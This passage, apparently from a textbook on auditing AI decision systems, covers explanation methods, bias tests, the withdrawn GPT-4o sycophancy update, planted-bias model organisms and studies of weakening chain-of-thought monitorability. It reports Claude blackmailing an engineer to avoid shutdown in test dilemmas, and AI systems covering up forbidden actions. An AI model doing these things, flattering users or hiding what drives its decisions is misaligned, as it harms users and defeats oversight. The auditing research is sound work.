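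Other auditors have found ways around a refusal. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe a court-ordered examination of facial recognition in Buenos Aires. Officials could legally search only for listed fugitives, but the examiners found searches for more than 15,000 other people. The auditors who found contaminated data in Salta's teenage pregnancy model worked from its published methodology. In Colombia, the civil-society group Fundación Karisma analysed a welfare classification system from documents alone.

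The Reuters Institute's *How journalists can hold algorithms accountable in India* recommends requesting contracts, impact assessments, user manuals and evaluation reports. But a right to see documents does not guarantee access to them. In a Pulitzer Center account of an investigation into Indian welfare algorithms, a reporter won an appeal for official files but never received them.

### Models that people can read

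Some models are so simple that anyone with access can follow them. A bank could, for example, refuse every applicant who has missed a payment in the past year or whose debts exceed half their income, and accept the rest. An auditor who reads these rules knows the result for every applicant, including those she would not have thought to test. Short rule lists, small decision trees and points tables like DUO's can all be read this way.

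A model is unreadable when it is too large or uses features nobody can interpret. No one can keep track of a decision tree with 5,000 branches, and a rule about "customer segment 7" is meaningless until someone explains who is in that segment.

Even a readable model can have effects that its readers miss. DUO's three criteria were easy to follow, but their unequal effect became visible only with data on students' origins.

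### Explaining a complex model after the fact

When a model is too complex to read, developers can use separate methods to explain its results. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change that would have reversed a decision, such as $2,000 less debt. A heat map highlights the parts of a picture that most affected an image model's answer. For models that use data in tables, developers often calculate Shapley values, which divide the model's score among its input features. Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 to share a group's winnings fairly among its members.

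Suppose the bank's model uses only two features, debt and time in the current job, and produces these scores:

| | Long time in job | Short time in job |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| High debt | 0.06 | 0.12 |

An applicant with high debt and a short time in her job scores 0.12. A reference applicant with low debt and a long time in the job scores 0.03. To explain the difference of 0.09, the auditor changes the reference applicant's features to match the real applicant's, one at a time, and repeats this for every possible order of the features.

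| Order | Effect of debt | Effect of time in job |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.03 | 0.12 − 0.06 = 0.06 |
| Time in job first | 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.07 | 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The two Shapley values add up to 0.09, so they account for the whole difference. For a model with *n* features, the general formula is:

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

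Here *φᵢ* is the Shapley value of feature *i*, and the sum covers every set *S* of the other features. The number of features in *S* is |*S*|, and *v*(*S*) is the score when those features have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. Twenty features have more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates the value from a sample of them or uses a shortcut for a particular type of model.

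A Shapley value is an average over different orders, so it does not predict what would happen if one feature changed. An auditor who subtracted the 0.04 for the applicant's short time in the job would expect her to score 0.08 without it. She would have scored 0.06, because a short time in the job raises the score more when debt is high.

The result also depends on the reference. If the auditor compares the applicant with someone who has low debt and also just started a job, the calculation attributes 0.07 to debt and nothing to time in the job. Both calculations are correct, but only one shows that the bank penalises people who have recently changed jobs. Developers can exploit choices like this to produce misleading explanations.

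Software often averages over many reference applicants. If it mixes their features freely with the applicant's, the model may score combinations that cannot exist, such as a 22-year-old who has had the same job for 30 years. The explanation then depends partly on how the model scores impossible people.

### Testing the explanations

Researchers have tested whether explanations of AI models are accurate, agree with each other and help people. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested heat maps meant to show which parts of an image affected a model's output. They replaced the numbers the models had learned with random ones, which should greatly change an accurate heat map. With some methods, the heat maps barely changed, so they could not have been showing what the model had learned. A method that fails this test is of little use to an auditor, though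 passing it doesn't prove that a method is accurate.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) found that popular explanation methods often differed on which features mattered, and that practitioners tended to resolve the differences with improvised rules of thumb. Two conflicting explanations may both be right, because they may rest on different comparisons, as with the two reference applicants in the bank example. But an organisation could pick the more convenient explanation, so an auditor should ask which methods it tried.

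Explanations can also give people too much confidence. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues found that data scientists over-trusted explanation tools and that few could accurately describe the charts the tools produced.

Even a readable model may not help people notice its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because the extra information overloaded them. An auditor with more time and training might do better, but the result is a reason to test whether staff can spot errors instead of assuming that an explanation will help.

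Explanations still help auditors decide what to test. If Shapley values suggest that postcode matters, an auditor can change the postcode in real applications and see how the scores change.

### Should high-stakes decisions use only readable models?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks organisations rely too heavily on these explanations. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argued that an explanation cannot be completely faithful to a complex model. If it were, it would give the same answer as the model for everyone, and the organisation could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that matches the model for 90 percent of applicants is wrong for the other 10 percent, and an applicant cannot tell which group she is in.

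Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. Her example is a short list of rules that predicts rearrest from age, sex and previous offences. It was about as accurate on data from Florida as the commercial tool at the centre of the ProPublica dispute. She therefore proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if a readable model performs equally well.

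Rudin's argument is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as loan applications. It is harder to apply to X-rays or speech, where complex models usually have a large advantage. She has worked on more readable image models, but a person cannot calculate their results by hand, as they could with a points table.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues instead that careful evidence of accuracy can matter more than an explanation. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked. The Swedish breast-screening trial supports his argument, since it measured the effect of using AI without anyone having to trace how the system read each X-ray. But few organisations run such trials, and a good average result does not help a patient or applicant challenge a mistake in her own case.

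Others object that people can manipulate a system more easily if they know its rules. This is a problem for a fraud detector and a reason to limit who sees its rules, but an auditor could still read them in confidence.

The bank can train a readable model on the same records and compare its accuracy with the complex model's. Suppose the complex model prevents two more defaults per 1,000 loans while approving the same number of people. At $9,000 per default, it saves $18 per loan. The board can then decide whether $18 per loan is worth giving up a model that its staff, auditors and customers could check. Without a comparison like this, an auditor has no reason to accept that the bank needs a complex model.

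### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is another output of the model, and it can leave out facts that affected the answer. An auditor therefore can't assume that it is a full account of how the model reached its decision, even though it reads like one.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks tested language models on hiring decisions, using CVs that differed only in signals of race or gender. Under some conditions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 recommended interviews for Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often than for White and male ones. Its decision changed with the signal for 63 CVs, and its written reasoning contained no acknowledgement of race or gender in any of those cases.

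*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated method for finding such omissions with only black-box access. A language model suggests facts that might affect a decision, such as an applicant's religion. The method then creates two versions of each application, changing only that fact, and counts how often the decision changes in each direction. If one direction is significantly more common and the written reasoning cites the fact in no more than 30 percent of those cases, the researchers call this an "unverbalized bias".

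Researchers tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. On 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the cases where the two decisions differed. In one pair, it called the ratio of debt to income an insurmountable concern for one applicant, but said good credit outweighed the same ratio for the other. An auditor who read only one of these explanations would probably have found it sensible.

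The method also found biases that the researchers had not specified in advance. Some models favoured loan applications that had a formal tone or came from people with better English. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any consistent effect, so an auditor still has to decide whether each one is unfair. For about a third of the biases, the plausible range of effect sizes includes zero, so these are best treated as leads for further testing. The method misses biases that nobody suggests. In 40 test cases, the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased, and the method detected the bias in 34.

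Other researchers have used hints to measure how often models fail to mention what influenced their answers. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours one answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether it acknowledges the hint in its reasoning. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Chen and colleagues found acknowledgement rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions and found rates of 39.7 to 89.9 percent.

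These rates depend partly on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. He also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the information in their answers, though answers are also usually shorter, which could explain some of the difference. Either way, an auditor who sees only the final answers will miss many acknowledgements.

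*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports similar omissions, as well as plainly illogical shortcuts, in response to ordinary questions that contain no contrived hints.

Written reasoning is more informative when a model needs it to solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks suggest that a difficult task may force a model to reason in writing, whereas a model screening CVs can easily produce a plausible justification for any decision. But fewer tasks now require written steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. 凤凰网科技, a Chinese technology news site, reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved maths problems that would take a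 strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take the student about six minutes.

This trend will probably continue. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing anything down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that some properties that make models easier to oversee are weakening faster than the team had expected.

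Written reasoning is still useful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends monitoring it alongside other safety methods, because it can reveal some misbehaviour, though not all. An auditor has a serious lead if a model writes that it rejected a woman because she might have children, but if the reasoning never mentions sex, the auditor has learned very little and still needs to run a counterfactual test.

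An auditor with access to a model's internals can also test whether it infers race from indirect clues. Karvonen and Marks measured the average difference in open-weight models' internal activity between text about Black people and text about White people. They then neutralised that difference while the models judged CVs that mentioned a college but not a race. This greatly reduced the models' preference for candidates from historically Black colleges, which suggests that the models had been inferring race. The evidence is good but not conclusive, since a college may also signal prestige or region. An outsider could not run the same test on a closed model.

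### What an auditor can conclude from outside

An auditor with only black-box access can reach firm conclusions about what a system does, though she cannot say that it is free of bias. If she submits 3,000 random applications and finds no errors, she can say with 95 percent confidence that errors affect fewer than about 1 in 1,000 similar applications submitted to that version of the system. If the decision repeatedly changes when she changes the name on an application, she can report this without knowing how the model works.

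Her report should also depend on why the system is opaque. If the bank has given her everything but the model is too complex to follow, she can judge it by its results, and her report should state that nobody could explain individual scores. If the bank has withheld its records, she should list what she requested and which questions she could not answer without it. Financial auditors in this position give a qualified opinion or decline to give one. The interviews that the IIA recommends cannot replace the missing records.

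Much then depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur compare the starting assumption in a statistical test to a legal presumption, such as innocence. If an audit presumes that a system is fair, the owner benefits from withholding evidence, and Telangana's system keeps running because nobody could test it. If the owner has to show that the system is fair, withholding evidence counts against the owner. The second rule could unfairly burden a small company with a harmless product. It is easier to justify for a government that can take away a family's food, especially since the government could have required access for auditors when it bought the software.

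## What changes when the system is a language model?

The bank in the loan example trained its own model, so an auditor could ask its staff why they had chosen the target, the records and the cut-off. If the bank instead uses a language model to read applications, another company made most of the design decisions, and made them for a product with many other uses. The bank's auditor may never meet those designers. She can still test the results, but she needs to know where people made judgements and which of those judgements the bank controls.

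### From raw text to a finished model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. People choose the collection, but most of it goes unread. Webster points out that text from the internet carries stereotypes, so even an applicant's name can activate associations with race, sex and class. The text can also shape behaviour that the designers never considered. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Anthropic's model Claude got its expectations of how AI systems behave partly from science fiction, and fell back on them in situations that its later training had not covered.

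OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT after this first stage. Training starts with examples of ideal responses, written by people or existing models. The company then gives the model new prompts, rates its responses using several "reward signals", and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. Staff decide which signals to use and how to weight them.

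Human raters often supply one of these signals by comparing pairs of responses. The developer's instructions tell them what to look for, such as whether to prefer a short answer or a cautious one, and their own tastes settle the rest. The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each response a reward *r*, usually on the assumption that

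P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ))

Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer a flattering answer to a frank one. The flattering answer then gets a reward about 0.41 higher. This does not lead the finished model to flatter people 60 percent of the time. In a standard version of the method, the result of training is

final odds of A over B = initial odds × e^((*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)/β)

where β is a number the developer picks to limit how far the model moves from its starting point. If the two answers were equally likely at first and β is 0.1, the trained model gives the flattering answer about 98 percent of the time. A modest majority among the raters has become nearly uniform behaviour, and the taste of the other 40 percent has almost disappeared.

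Some developers also train on written principles. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have. An auditor can take criteria from such a document, but Anthropic warns that Claude might not always live up to it. The values a model expresses may also depend on its version and the language of the conversation. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) examined this in 300,000 real conversations.

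The organisation that deploys the model, here the bank, adds the last layer of judgement. It writes the prompt, which might tell the model to "be strict about gaps in employment", and chooses the model version and settings. The bank's auditor can usually read this layer in full, and the bank can change it in an afternoon.

### Which purpose should the auditor test?

Under the IIA's framework, auditors compare a system's results with its original objective, but a general-purpose model has no single objective. OpenAI tests new versions on tasks including mathematics, coding and conversation, and treats the scores as a proxy for how useful the model is to its users. OpenAI did not build ChatGPT specifically to choose a finance manager, but Webster cites a survey by the company Resume Builder in which half of managers used AI to inform decisions about their staff, including promotions and dismissals.

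The purpose has to come from whoever chose to use the model for a particular task. An employer that screens CVs with a chatbot can state what it wants from the screening, and the auditor can test the results against that. If the employer never wrote a purpose down, the auditor can reconstruct it from the same kinds of records as for any other system.

She should also test the exact configuration in use. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave the same medical cases to 24 configurations of 17 language models. The same White male patients received the higher dose of an opioid painkiller in 6 to 93 percent of responses, depending on the configuration. Some of this spread may come from differences in prompt format and in the software running the models, but those are also part of any tool a hospital uses, so the hospital can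 learn little about its own tool from an audit of a different configuration.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The company's account, published on 2 May, shows how a design decision can defeat a system's purpose even while the measurements look good.

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, staff tested many small changes separately and then combined them. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

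The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic: it favoured pleasing users over giving them good answers. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be dangerous for people who had mental health problems or relied on the chatbot emotionally.

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It has not published the weights of its reward signals, but invented numbers can show how this could happen. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the company rates two possible replies from 0 to 1.

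| Reply | Main signal | User feedback | Reward from main signal only | Reward with 30% weight on feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The main signal still favours the frank reply and still has most of the weight, but training now pushes the model towards flattery.

Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests of ability and behaviour. In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users and compare their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release focused on direct harm by malicious users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

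The company also had experienced staff talk to the model, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back an update with good test results. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, the company could see from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, to reduce the harm quickly, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

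The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this fault. They relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added to training, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on them. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on its community forum, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user may like being told that her plan is brilliant but regret following it a year later, after the test has ended.

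An auditor who listed the behaviours the Model Spec discouraged and asked for the test of each would have found, before release, that there was none for sycophancy. She might also have asked what people were using ChatGPT for. OpenAI admitted that it had not paid enough attention to how many people had started to seek deeply personal advice, where flattery does the most damage.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment in which staff retrained the model without the feedback signal. The signal is a plausible cause, but the account does not establish how much it contributed. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, so testing the changes one at a time would not have been enough.

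### Name-swapping tests in hiring

Outsiders cannot retrain ChatGPT, but they can change the name in a prompt and see whether its answer changes. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran this test on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real adverts for entry-level jobs in the United States and created four pairs of fictitious applicants for each. The applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among White Americans. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering the applicant a telephone interview.

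Each model judged 24,024 pairs. Only the pairs with two different answers carry information about a gap. If *b* of them favour the White name and *c* the Black name, McNemar's test calculates

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

and treats a value above 3.84 as statistically significant. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo favoured the White name in 953 pairs and the Black name in 443. The gap is 510 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points, and χ² is about 186. It is somewhat larger than the 1.6-point gap that economists found when they sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to human recruiters at large US companies.

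None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of those results are not significant after correction for testing many models. The results for sex, which come from a larger set of pairs, followed a similar pattern.

| Model | Race gap (points) | Sex gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 in favour of White names | 1.92 in favour of men |
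| Claude 3 Haiku | No significant gap | 5.80 in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favour of Black names | 2.12 in favour of women |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.67 in favour of Black names | 0.18 in favour of women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No significant gap | No significant gap |

Gao and colleagues think that developers' efforts to remove bias first overcorrected and then moved closer to neutrality. This is possible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and did not have the developers' training records.

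Gaps of this size matter more when the employer is more selective. If a model selects 50 percent of one group and 47 percent of the other, the impact ratio is 0.94. If it selects 10 and 7 percent, the ratio is 0.70, which fails the four-fifths rule.

The net gap can also be small even when changing the name often changes the answer. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers for 3,643 pairs, about 15 percent of the total. Its 3.01-point gap implies that the model favoured the Black name in roughly 2,180 of these pairs and the White name in roughly 1,460. Most of these differences cancelled out, so individual names or tiny changes in the text probably affected many applicants in ways that had little to do with race.

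Other studies report different results. Webster cites one in which models preferred CVs with White-associated names in 85 percent of tests, and another in which several models gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones. Karvonen and Marks found that models could favour Black and female candidates. Young and Matthews report a preregistered study of hiring, lending and medical triage in which none of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction. These studies used different models, names and tasks, so their results can all be correct. An auditor cannot assume which group a model will favour, and should test for a gap in either direction.

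### Pain treatment and random variation

Doctors in the United States have long given Black and Hispanic patients less treatment for pain than White patients, so a model trained on medical text might do the same. Young and Matthews tested this with short descriptions of patients in pain, such as one with a broken thigh bone. They wrote each case for eight identities, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. Some versions stated the patient's race and sex, while others gave only a name, with two names for each group so that one unusual name could not determine the result.

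The two studies found almost no difference between identities. In the larger one, none of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction, and every difference in the pain rating was reliably smaller than one point on a scale from 0 to 10. The few differences that were significant within a single model favoured Black patients.

The result for opioids is much weaker. The first of the two studies could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. Young and Matthews cite research in an emergency department where 45 percent of women and 56 percent of men received an opioid. A model could have had the same 11-point gap without the first study detecting it. The researchers also wrote the first study's six cases with help from a language model, and no clinician reviewed them. The 50 cases added in the second study were written by clinicians.

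Before interpreting a name test, an auditor needs to know the noise floor, which is how often the model changes its answer when given the same prompt again. Young and Matthews cite a study of medical AI agents in which this rate ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent across six models. In their own earlier audit of emergency triage, swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9 and 43.8 percent of decisions, depending on the model. The two studies used different tasks, but some of the lower figures in the triage audit could be mostly noise.

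Suppose the bank's language model reverses 9 percent of its decisions when staff resubmit an application unchanged. The auditor swaps the names on 1,000 applications, and 110 decisions change. About 90 would probably have changed anyway, so it would be misleading to report that the name changed 11 percent of decisions. If 60 of the changes favour one group and 50 the other, the net gap is one percentage point, which chance could easily explain. If all 110 favour the same group, the auditor has strong evidence of bias, even though the overall rate of change is only slightly above 9 percent.

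### Wording, order and realistic context

An audit's findings can depend on how the auditor signals race. Developers train models to be careful about race and sex, so a model may respond cautiously to an explicit label and differently to a name. Young and Matthews report that a study of 14.8 million prompts found that different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects, and that conclusions about bias varied with the cue in both size and direction. A test that uses only names measures only the effect of those names, so the auditor can add other cues that appear in real applications, such as membership of a student society.

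The form of the question also affects the results. In the study with 36 planned comparisons, switching between rating applicants separately and ranking them against each other had effects about as large as the demographic ones. When applicants are ranked, the order in which they appear can also affect the result. Suppose a model picks the first of two equal CVs 60 percent of the time. If the auditor always puts the White applicant first, she will record a 20-point gap between the groups that has nothing to do with race. She can avoid this by submitting every pair in both orders.

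A test can also miss bias if its prompt is too simple. Karvonen and Marks found that models that treated groups alike in a simple test favoured Black and female candidates once the prompt included realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the best applicants. An auditor should therefore start from the employer's real prompt and add nothing that reveals it is a test.

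Many employers have a model summarise CVs before a person or another model decides. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) studied nearly a million such summaries from four models, changing only the names on the CVs. The facts in the summaries stayed largely the same, but the evaluative language shifted slightly, mainly in the most extreme cases. When a language model then made simulated hiring decisions from the summaries, its decisions shifted in both directions and did not consistently harm one group.

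Ordinary fairness measures can miss decisions that change with the applicant's name. If changing the names on 100 applications turns five rejections into acceptances and five acceptances into rejections, the selection rate stays the same and the impact ratio is 1, even though ten people's results have changed. An auditor can detect this by counting changes in both directions and comparing the total with the noise floor.

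### A crowd-sourced audit of AI agents

Most name tests concern hiring or medicine, but people increasingly use AI agents, which carry out tasks on their behalf, for shopping, travel and other everyday matters. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for bias across a wider range of activities. They took the activities from a US government survey of how people spend their time and had GPT-5.4 turn them into situations with two reasonable choices, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The model also generated 20 characters for each group, with groups defined by race, gender identity or political ideology. It then played each character and made a choice.

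The researchers found significant differences between groups in 506 cases. Only 25 percent of "very conservative" characters completed the census online, compared with 100 percent of those in every other ideological group. Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels, such as an online booking system, 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 57.4 percent for White, Black and Asian characters. An agent that made the same assumption about a real user might text a plumber instead of requesting a written estimate, which would leave the user with less evidence for a later complaint.

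The 506 cases do not show how common such bias is, because the researchers were looking for it. They tried 804 combinations of activity and type of group, and when a situation showed no difference, they could have the model write up to three more situations. With four attempts at the usual 5 percent threshold, a combination with no real difference has about a 19 percent chance of showing a statistically significant one, so chance could account for up to about 150 of the cases.

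Most of the cases are probably not flukes. When the researchers reran 306 of them on models from Google and Alibaba, the groups came out in the same order more than 92 percent of the time. But the reruns used the same characters, including their personalities and preferences. If GPT-5.4 had written non-binary characters as private people, another model would only have had to follow that description to reproduce the pattern. The stereotype may therefore have entered when GPT-5.4 invented the characters, and an agent serving a real person with her own stated preferences might behave differently.

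The researchers next asked 500 US adults to choose which of two cases more urgently needed review, for a total of 8,010 comparisons. Individuals agreed only slightly more often than chance. Overall, they prioritized cases with higher stakes and cases where every member of a group had made the same choice. The size of the gap mattered only for political ideology.

Participants' explanations revealed a weakness of using the public as auditors. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this portrayed women as fearful, while another thought it was realistic. People often dismissed differences that matched what they already believed, so a public review can miss familiar stereotypes. The method helps find cases that experts would overlook, but a low ranking does not show that a case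 is harmless.

### Planting a bias to test the auditor

An auditor may find no bias because there is none or because her method is poor. Researchers can tell these apart by planting a bias in a model and checking whether an auditor discovers it. They call such a model a model organism, after the animals biologists use in experiments.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to show one of three biases when answering medical questions. The biases were to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommend aggressive treatment for young patients, and recommend low doses for Asian patients. The training data also included cases without the relevant characteristic, so that each model learned to give the biased answer only when the characteristic was present.

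The auditor was an AI agent. It received ten examples of the model's answers in cases where the bias could appear, then had 15 turns to question the model or use tools for inspecting its internals. It then described any bias it had found, and another language model scored the description's accuracy from 1 to 5. Wang and colleagues ran this audit three times on each of 163 versions.

The agent was best at finding the racial bias, then the gender bias, then the age bias. Its success depended heavily on the model's written reasoning mentioning the patient's characteristic (a correlation of 0.79). Access to the model's internals helped with the racial bias, but one tool, which pushes a model towards honest answers, lowered the agent's score for the age bias by 0.21.

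All 163 versions contained a bias, so the experiment cannot show how often the agent would wrongly report bias in a fair model. The agent also started with ten examples that hinted at the bias, which a real auditor would not have. Results may also depend on how researchers plant the bias. Some training methods damaged the models' medical knowledge, and among versions with the racial bias, those that kept more of that knowledge revealed more about the bias. An agent's success with planted biases therefore may not predict how well it would find accidental ones.

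Better tools for reading a model's internal activity may help auditors. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained models to translate another model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. Agents with these translations were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. The translations also revealed traits that a model could infer about a user, such as gender. This could help an auditor when an application doesn't state those traits.

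### Do trained-in intentions carry over to new situations?

A developer may train a model to treat people fairly in the situations its staff thought of. An auditor needs to know whether that training will also work in situations the staff did not consider, such as a bank's loan applications. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic and concerns misconduct by AI agents, not bias between groups.

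Kutasov and colleagues studied tests in which Claude faces a fictional dilemma and can, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on about 10,000 very similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well. Misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the training examples also included good reasons for behaving well, it fell to about 3 percent.

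The researchers also trained the model on conversations in which it advises a person with an ethical dilemma instead of facing one itself. This matched the best result from training on dilemmas like those in the test, using about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model did better on a broader set of tests. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent.

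Training a model on cases like those in a test can improve its score more than its behaviour, which leaves auditors with a test that is worse at detecting the problem. This happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly in this way. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), another researcher at Anthropic, was less optimistic. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, meant to make a model behave as its developer intends, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also described recent cases in which Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

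The two positions are closer than they look. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious kind of training carried over badly, and they did not claim to have solved the problem. They and Lindsey disagree mainly about how much improved methods can achieve. Kutasov and colleagues have more precise evidence, but it comes from older models and a limited set of tests. Lindsey was writing about newer models that people had used for real work, where developers meet situations they did not plan for.

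*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some support for the optimistic view. The researchers had AI agents develop training methods to correct ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on larger models. However, Anthropic cautions that the researchers did not check whether the improvements would persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

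Fairness training may be just as uneven. The names that Gao and colleagues used come from lists published in 2004 and 2022, and language models have probably been trained on those lists and on many discussions of the experiments that used them. A model could have learned to treat "Emily" and "Lakisha" equally in a hiring test but still treat two loan applicants unequally when only their addresses and schools indicate their backgrounds. The bank's auditor should write new cases based on its own applications and keep them private so that developers can't train on them.

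## What can be done about bias once it is found?

An organisation can act on a bias at any stage, from the choice of target to the decision to switch the system off. Acting where the bias arose usually works best. The bank's model, for example, refused many seasonal workers because it counted only the months in their current job. With a more lenient cut-off, the bank would approve more of them, but also many riskier applicants. A better measure of employment would correct the mistake itself.

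| Remedy | How it works | Main cost | What to test again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine the target | The model learns to predict something closer to the system's purpose, as when the hospital score's manufacturer tried adding health to cost | Records of the better outcome may be incomplete or take years to collect | The validity of the new target, then accuracy and every group comparison |
| Collect or reweight data | New records fill gaps, or some existing records count for more in training | Time, money and privacy for new records; reweighting can distort a real pattern | Results on recent cases that played no part in the repair |
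| Drop or add features | The model loses a misleading fact or gains an informative one | Lower accuracy, or more personal data | Whether other features now carry the same information |
| Constrain training | Training penalises gaps between groups as well as wrong predictions | Some accuracy, and legal risk | Groups and measures that the penalty left out |
| Change the cut-off | Scores stay the same, but the decision changes for people near the line | More of one kind of error | Both kinds of error, for each group |
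| Limit the use | The system handles only the cases it handles well | Staff time for the rest | Staff decisions, by group |
| Withdraw the system | People or an older method take over | The investment, and any benefit the system brought | The replacement, by the same measures |

When developers constrain training, they change what the model tries to minimise. In a simple version, this is

prediction error + λ × gap in approval rates

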